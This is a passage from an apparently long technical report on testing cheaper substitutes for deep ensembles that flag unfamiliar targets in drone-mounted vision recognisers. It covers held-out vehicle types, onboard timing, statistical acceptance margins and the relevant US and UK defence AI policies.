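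Counter-drone systems have a similar problem with birds, which often trigger false alarms. *An Uncertainty Quantification Framework for Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems Using Deep Ensembles* (2022) applies an ensemble to camera images collected in the field. It reports low uncertainty on ordinary test images and high uncertainty on "out-of-distribution" ones. But the study created the out-of-distribution images by altering familiar ones, so they resemble a known drone seen through a dirty lens. The result does not show whether the ensemble would flag a new model of drone or a species of bird missing from its training data.

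### Loss and cost by method

Few studies measured both detection of unfamiliar targets and resource use on embedded hardware. Klein timed shared-backbone heads on small Arm processors and tested them on handwritten digits. Lamaakal and colleagues ran their scores on microcontrollers, using digits, small photographs and spoken commands. Sudhakar and colleagues measured energy use on a Jetson AGX Orin, but for distance estimation, without testing whether the system could flag unseen object types. Among the comparisons in this section, Postels and colleagues used a V100 GPU, Xia and Bouganis used a server CPU and a V100, and Yoon and Kim used an RTX 4060 desktop card. Those timings are a better guide to the methods' relative speed than to how many milliseconds they would take on a drone.

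The table shows how far each method's AUROC fell below that of a deep ensemble in the same study, on photographs or digits. A negative number means the method did better than the ensemble. The ensembles had three to five members in most tests and 100 in one test of distillation. Two rows use AUPR points because the comparison with an ensemble is available only in that metric. A blank cell means no measurement is available.

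| Method | Added cost on board | Loss, near | Loss, far | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, confidence or entropy | Almost none | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.03 | Fairly strong: several groups agree |
| One network, energy | Almost none | 0.04 | −0.01 to 0.02 | Moderate: one study, several far sets |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Nine more passes for ten predictions | −0.06 | 0.05 | Weak: one study |
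| Heads on a shared backbone | A few per cent if the heads are small | | 0.00 | Weak: digits only |
| MIMO | 2% more operations | 0.01 | 0.03 | Weak: one study |
| Packed-Ensembles | 1% more operations, or over twice as many in a larger version | 0.02 | 0.02 | Weak: one study, but a second also found poor results |
| Plain Mahalanobis distance | Almost none | | | Moderate: often worse than plain confidence |
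| DUQ | Up to 25% more time | −0.01 to 0.06 | 0.01 to 0.09 | Moderate: mostly worse, by varying amounts |
| SNGP | 20 to 60% more time | −0.10 to 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.04 | Moderate: studies disagree on near inputs |
| DDU | About 35% more time | 0.01 to 0.12 | 0.00 to 0.27 | Weak: studies disagree sharply |
| Standard evidential network | Small | 2 AUPR points | 2 AUPR points | Moderate on far inputs, weak on near |
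| Evidential mixture | About 10% more time than a standard evidential network | −0.1 AUPR points | −6.8 AUPR points | Weak: developers' own test |
| SNAP-UQ (surprise between layers) | About 2% more computation | | −0.02 | Weak: developers' own test, some doubtful figures |
| Distilled Dirichlet student | Almost none | 0.03 to 0.05 | 0.01 to 0.08 | Moderate: two groups, training is difficult |
| Distilled range student | Small extra calculation | | −0.02 | Weak: developers' own test |
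| One larger network | Depends on its size | | | Moderate: gains on far inputs are unreliable |

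## Testing a cheaper method before accepting it

A buyer can't tell from published results whether a substitute for an ensemble is good enough for its needs, because the same method can match the ensemble in one study and fall far behind in another. Suppliers' descriptions help even less. Unmanned Systems Technology reports that Sightline Intelligence's recognition software reduces false classifications by rejecting inputs unlike its training data instead of forcing them into a class. The article gives no figures for missed unfamiliar inputs, false alarms or running time, so a buyer's test team would have to measure them.

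The team can do this in six steps:

1. Train a full ensemble and run it on a ground computer as the reference.
2. Keep whole types of vehicle out of training, both near and far, instead of holding back random images.
3. Run the substitute on the flight computer, after conversion, at operating temperature and with the other software running.
4. Compare it with other methods that use the same time and energy.
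5. Set the threshold on familiar vehicles only, then count missed flags.
6. Accept the substitute only if its loss against the reference stays within a margin fixed in advance.

The buyer should write the margin down before anyone sees a result, even though the team applies it last.

### A reference that stays on the ground

Comparing the substitute with the ensemble shows how much the platform's limits reduce detection performance. The ensemble has no time limit, so the team can run five or ten members at full precision on a desktop computer. The members should have the same backbone and training images as the substitute, because otherwise a gap between the two could come from the data instead of the method.

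Building the ensemble therefore requires the supplier's training images. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), on operational testing of AI-enabled systems, requires the department's programme managers to give testers access to the training data and the model's technical specifications. The manual also warns that the same data can produce different models in different training runs, so the team should train the substitute several times and report the spread in results, which was large for DDU in the tests by Postels and colleagues.

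The team should also test one ordinary network, using its softmax confidence as the uncertainty score. A substitute that doesn't outperform this baseline isn't worth adopting, even if it performs almost as well as the ensemble.

### Holding out types instead of images

If a team holds back a random tenth of its images for testing, every type of vehicle in the test will also be in the training set. The test will contain no unfamiliar targets, so it will measure accuracy only on familiar vehicles.

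Inkawhich's radar study tested detection of unfamiliar targets properly, by holding back three of ten vehicle types from training. A team with ten types could hold back three per round and cover every type in four rounds. With a five-member ensemble, each round requires six networks, five for the ensemble and one for the method being tested. That makes 24 networks in total, all trained on the ground.

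Rotation tests the method, but the recogniser that goes into service will probably have learned all ten types. To test that finished network, the team needs vehicles the developer never had. The US manual provides for this with an independent test set, which must include out-of-distribution samples. The set shares no examples with the developer's data, and testers do not show it to the developer.

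However, the manual says those samples are meant to show robustness to changing operational and environmental conditions. A developer could argue that T-72s in snow meet that description, so a buyer who wants unfamiliar types in the test should name them in the test plan.

Each held-out vehicle type must stay out of every stage of development, including pretraining, distillation and any auxiliary images used to teach the network to be uncertain. The team should film held-out vehicles with the same camera and on the same ground as the familiar ones. Otherwise, a high score may only show that the method detects a change of camera or ground. The test should also include familiar vehicles in new weather and terrain, because those are likely to cause false alarms.

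The team should choose which types to hold out based on the mission. For a tank recogniser, near types might include friendly or neutral vehicles that resemble enemy ones, and far types might include tractors, buses and ambulances. The team should report near and far results separately.

### Measuring on the computer that will fly

Conversion to 8-bit numbers can weaken an uncertainty score without changing any predicted labels, so the team should test the exact compiled file that will fly. It can record video once and play it into the flight module at the camera's frame rate while tracking, navigation and video compression run as usual. The team can later run the ensemble on the ground with the same frames to compare the two methods.

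The run should be as long and as hot as the timing test described earlier, and the software should log each score and when it arrives. If a score arrives after the rest of the system has acted on the label, the team should treat that target as unflagged. For example, if a recogniser flags 30 of 50 unfamiliar vehicles, but three of those scores arrive too late because heat has slowed the chip, it has missed 23 vehicles rather than 20.

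The US manual requires evaluators to consider the effects of compressing or converting a model. It allows them to test in a partly simulated environment or "another operational environment" instead of on the flight computer, so a buyer who wants measurements taken while the module is hot has to ask for them.

### The same time and energy for every candidate

The ground reference shows how much detection performance a substitute loses. To find out whether a different method would make better use of the same onboard computer, the team also has to compare methods at equal running time and energy.

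Research papers often skip this test. In *Budget-Aligned Epistemic Uncertainty for Onboard UAV Trajectory Prediction*, Jia, Fu and colleagues (2026) criticise evaluations that compare a method using one forward pass with a method using several but ignore the difference in computation. The team, from Northwestern Polytechnical University in China, built a protocol that measures computation by the number of forward passes, the number of arithmetic operations and the running time.

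Jia and colleagues used it to test a version of DDU that predicts a drone's flight path. Their version adds a step that converts each input's density into a variance with isotonic calibration, which fits a curve that moves in only one direction. A less familiar input therefore never gets a lower variance than a more familiar one. This extra processing added about 8.5% overhead to an ordinary prediction, and the method ran about 4.6 times faster than an ensemble of five models.

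Those two figures are consistent, since 5 divided by 1.085 is 4.6. They also suggest that the ensemble ran all five passes instead of being limited to the computation of one. The protocol therefore seems to account for differences in computation more than it equalises them. The safety result is more striking because the ensemble did worse with more computation. In one demanding simulated scenario, the probability that a trajectory survived was 0.92 with the single network and 0.45 with the ensemble.

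A buyer of a recogniser can reuse the protocol but can't rely on the numbers. Jia and colleagues timed the methods on a CPU that stood in for the drone's computer, and they simulated all the flights. Postels and colleagues measured DDU's overhead at about 35% on a data-centre GPU, four times the figure here. Predicting a path is also a different task from detecting a new type of vehicle.

For a recogniser, the team could fix a budget per vehicle and let each candidate method use it differently. The table assumes 33 ms of spare time on an Orin Nano, where ViT-Base takes 6.3 ms per crop at the 25 W setting. The energy figures assume the module draws the full 25 W.

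| Use of the budget | Time | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Five ensemble members on one crop | 32 ms | 0.79 J |
| One network about five times as slow, on one crop | 32 ms | 0.79 J |
| DDU with 8.5% overhead, on four crops | 27 ms | 0.69 J |
| DDU with 35% overhead, on three crops | 26 ms | 0.64 J |

A test that gave DDU one crop and the ensemble five passes would understate what DDU can do on this drone. DDU should also get five passes, each on a crop from a different frame. The four extra crops will help less than four independent ones would.

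### Counting missed flags

Each method needs its own threshold, because scores from different methods are on different scales. The team sets the threshold using only familiar vehicles. It runs 1,000 sightings of them through the method and puts the threshold just above the 950th lowest score.

Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the test contains 1,000 familiar and 50 unfamiliar sightings, and that FPR95 is 30% for the ensemble and 40% for the substitute.

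| | Ensemble | Substitute |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 50 of 1,000 | 50 of 1,000 |
| Missed flags | 15 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| Share of accepted labels that belong to unfamiliar vehicles | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 41% | 38% |

The substitute misses five more unfamiliar vehicles for the same number of false alarms. (In a real test, the false alarms would scatter around 50, because the team should count them on different familiar sightings from those that set the threshold.)

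The bottom two rows depend on how common unfamiliar vehicles are. If only five appeared among 1,000 familiar ones, the substitute would flag three of the five, alongside 50 false alarms. Only about one flag in 18 would be correct, and an operator might start to ignore the flags. A team should therefore estimate the mix of vehicles in the area of operations before deciding that a 5% false-alarm rate is tolerable.

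### How much worse is acceptable

In the example, the substitute's miss rate is 10 percentage points higher than the ensemble's. With only 50 unfamiliar sightings, some of that gap could be luck. Both methods judged the same vehicles, so the useful cases are those where they differ. If the substitute alone missed b vehicles, the ensemble alone missed c, and there were n in total, then:

gap = (b − c) / n

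standard error = √[b + c − (b − c)² / n] / n

Suppose both methods missed the same 13 vehicles, the substitute missed another 7, and the ensemble missed another 2. The gap between their miss rates has a standard error of about 5.8 points and a 95% confidence interval from roughly −1 to 21 points, so the substitute could be as good as the ensemble or much worse.

If the buyer had set a margin of 15 points, the substitute would not pass yet, because the interval extends beyond 15. The buyer should set the margin before seeing the results, because someone who chose it afterward could settle on 25 and approve the substitute.

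A tighter margin requires a larger test. If the true gap is 10 points and the methods disagree as often as in this example, the team needs about 530 independent sightings for an 80% chance of passing with a 15-point margin, and about 130 with a 20-point margin.

A margin alone is not enough, because the reference method may perform poorly. In Xia and Bouganis's 2022 study, a single network nearly matched the five-network ensemble on near images, so it would fall within almost any margin while missing four in five unfamiliar targets. The buyer should also set a maximum miss rate, separately for near and far types.

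The UK Ministry of Defence's directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), contains a similar idea for cases where AI replaces an existing approach. Project teams must consider whether the old performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, the directive suggests showing that the new system is "Globally At Least Equivalent" to them.

Often there will be no earlier performance target for flagging unfamiliar vehicles. Moore wrote in 2023 that most computer vision at the tactical edge had no measure of uncertainty. The buyer can then use the ground ensemble as the standard, as long as they remember that a new system equivalent to it "globally" could still handle one type of vehicle much worse.

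### How many trials

Some buyers may want a direct guarantee, such as a miss rate below 5%. If the true miss rate were exactly 5%, the chance of no misses in n independent trials would be 0.95ⁿ, which is 5.1% for 58 trials and 4.8% for 59. So 59 trials without a miss are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the miss rate is below 5%.

| Miss rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no misses |
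|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The substitute in the worked example, which misses 40% of unfamiliar vehicles, would usually fail within the first two or three trials. But even a recogniser that misses only 1% has just a 55% chance of getting through 59 trials without a miss. A plan that allows one miss in 93 trials gives the same 95% confidence, and this better recogniser would pass it 76% of the time. The team has to choose its plan before testing starts, because adding trials after a miss would weaken the guarantee.

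The calculation only works if the trials are independent, and consecutive video frames are not. At 30 frames a second, a camera collects 59 pictures of one tractor in two seconds. If the method flags the first picture, it will probably flag the rest, so the 59 pictures only show how the method handles one tractor on one occasion.

A standard formula estimates how many independent trials a set of images is worth:

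effective trials = N / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

N is the total number of images, m is the number of images per vehicle, and ρ is the correlation between results for the same vehicle, from 0 to 1. With 1,000 images of 20 vehicles, m is 50. The images then count as about 39 trials if ρ is 0.5 and about 22 if ρ is 0.9, and neither is enough for the 59-trial test. The simplest safe rule is to count each vehicle as one trial, with one flag decision made as the fielded software would make it.

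Even 59 different vehicles may not be enough if they are all tractors, because the result then applies only to tractors. For a claim about unfamiliar types in general, each type counts as one trial. If a team holds out five types and the recogniser handles all five well, it could still fail on up to 45% of other types, at 95% confidence. That figure assumes the team drew the five at random from everything the recogniser might meet, but in practice the team will have used whatever vehicles it could borrow or film. Few programmes could find 59 unfamiliar types, so buyers should treat any general miss rate for "unknown vehicles" with suspicion and ask which types the team tested.

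### Results that look better than they are

A test with too many easy targets can make a recogniser look better than it is. Suppose a method fails to flag 5% of unfamiliar vehicles that look very different from its training classes (far) and 80% of those that look similar (near). With 40 far and 10 near vehicles, it misses 10 of 50, or 20%. With 25 of each, it misses about 21, or 42%. A supplier can therefore halve the reported miss rate by including a larger share of easy vehicles, such as tractors.

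Averages can also hide a type that the method never flags. In the worked example, with ten sightings of each of five types, the substitute's 20 missed flags might be one tractor, two buses, three howitzers, four bulldozers and all ten T-62s. Its average miss rate would still be 40%. If a neutral or friendly army in the area uses the T-62, those ten misses matter more than the average. The team should publish the number of missed flags for every type and set a limit for the worst one.

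Tuning on the test targets is harder to spot. A supplier who can see the targets' scores can set the threshold just below the lowest one and report no missed targets. The next new vehicle may score lower and be missed, and the false-alarm rate at that threshold may be far above 5%.

Choosing the scoring formula has the same effect as choosing the threshold. Suppose a supplier tries ten formulas on the same 50 vehicles, and each really misses 40%. If their errors were unrelated, the best of the ten would appear to miss only about 29%, by luck. Real formulas tend to make some of the same errors, so the effect would be smaller, but it could still account for much of a 10-point gap. The developer should choose the formula on one set of held-out types, and the test team should test it on another.

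Desktop timings make every method look fast enough, and the ratios between methods' running times are unreliable too. In Xia and Bouganis's tests, the ratio of a Packed-Ensemble's running time to a single network's was about 1.5 times as large on a V100 as on a server CPU. A buyer who multiplies a Jetson's time for one pass by a ratio measured on another processor could misjudge the method's running time by half a frame or more.

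### What American and British policy asks for

The current public text of Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, from January 2023, does not mention out-of-distribution inputs. The closest it comes is its definition of failure, which lists "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" among the possible causes. The directive requires developers to minimise the probability and consequences of failures, but adds that this does not mean minimising risk by never engaging targets. A recogniser that flagged every input as unfamiliar would therefore not be acceptable.

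The directive's monitoring requirement applies to the programme more than to the onboard computer. Before an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval enters service, officials must verify that a monitoring regime is in place to identify changes in the environment, the data inputs and the way forces use the weapon. Onboard uncertainty scores could provide evidence of such changes, as could analysts' reviews of footage after each mission. A one-way munition with no transmitter sends back neither scores nor footage, so its programme would need another source of evidence.

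The directive also requires tests to confirm that developers can quickly reprogram the software on new data, and that later changes have not degraded critical safety features. If a programme counts the unfamiliar-target flag as such a feature, it must retest the flag after each retraining. Replacing an approved ensemble with a method that needs less computation could require a new senior review, if the algorithms change enough to fall outside the original approval.

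This text may change. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, the White House ordered on 5 June 2026 that the directive be updated within 90 days, and the department must then review it every year. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to ask the defence secretary how the department would limit the risks if the revision sped up fielding or shortened testing. The 90 days ended in early September, so a test team should check which version applies before it writes a plan.

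DoD Manual 5000.101 goes further than the directive in addressing unfamiliar inputs. Besides the independent test set, it requires test plans to account for conditions that could push a system outside its expected limits. It suggests measuring how similar the test data are to the training data as one way to judge whether a test is adequate. A test team could use this measurement to show that its held-out vehicles don't all differ so much from the training vehicles that they are easy to detect as unfamiliar.

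For systems in service, the manual requires test organisations to support monitoring, for example through automatic alerts or automatic disengagement, and to enable timely detection of data drift, a gradual change in the inputs. A flag for unfamiliar targets would fit this description, but the manual does not require one on board or set a maximum miss rate. It mainly covers supervised learning and excludes generative AI, so it might not apply to a recogniser built on a large image-and-text model. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers the earlier tests done during development.

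Britain's JSP 936 has the most direct requirement about unfamiliar inputs. Project teams must define an appropriate response to "reasonably expected inputs outside of the intended design" and demonstrate it. For a tank recogniser, tractors, buses and unseen tank variants are reasonable to expect, so a supplier would have to show what the recogniser does with each. The recogniser doesn't have to flag them as unfamiliar. The UK Ministry of Defence also accepts that nobody can identify every input of this kind.

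The directive also recommends that a separate team verify the model on data that include cases outside its intended conditions. Performance targets must be clear, and the confidence that the model meets them must match the risk of failure. That would justify a larger test for a munition that selects its own target than for a camera that only alerts an operator. The directive also calls for planners to decide how they will track and report performance throughout the system's life.

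In a 2025 report, the UK Ministry of Defence called JSP 936 its principal policy framework for the safe and responsible adoption of AI. But the directive's cover note describes it as in many ways an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are still in development. Project teams that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to reach compliance. *AI Assurance in UK Defence* (Cockburn and Farrow, 2026) examines the practical difficulties of applying the directive. For now, a buyer in either country has to specify the held-out vehicle types, the margin and the maximum miss rate in its own contract.
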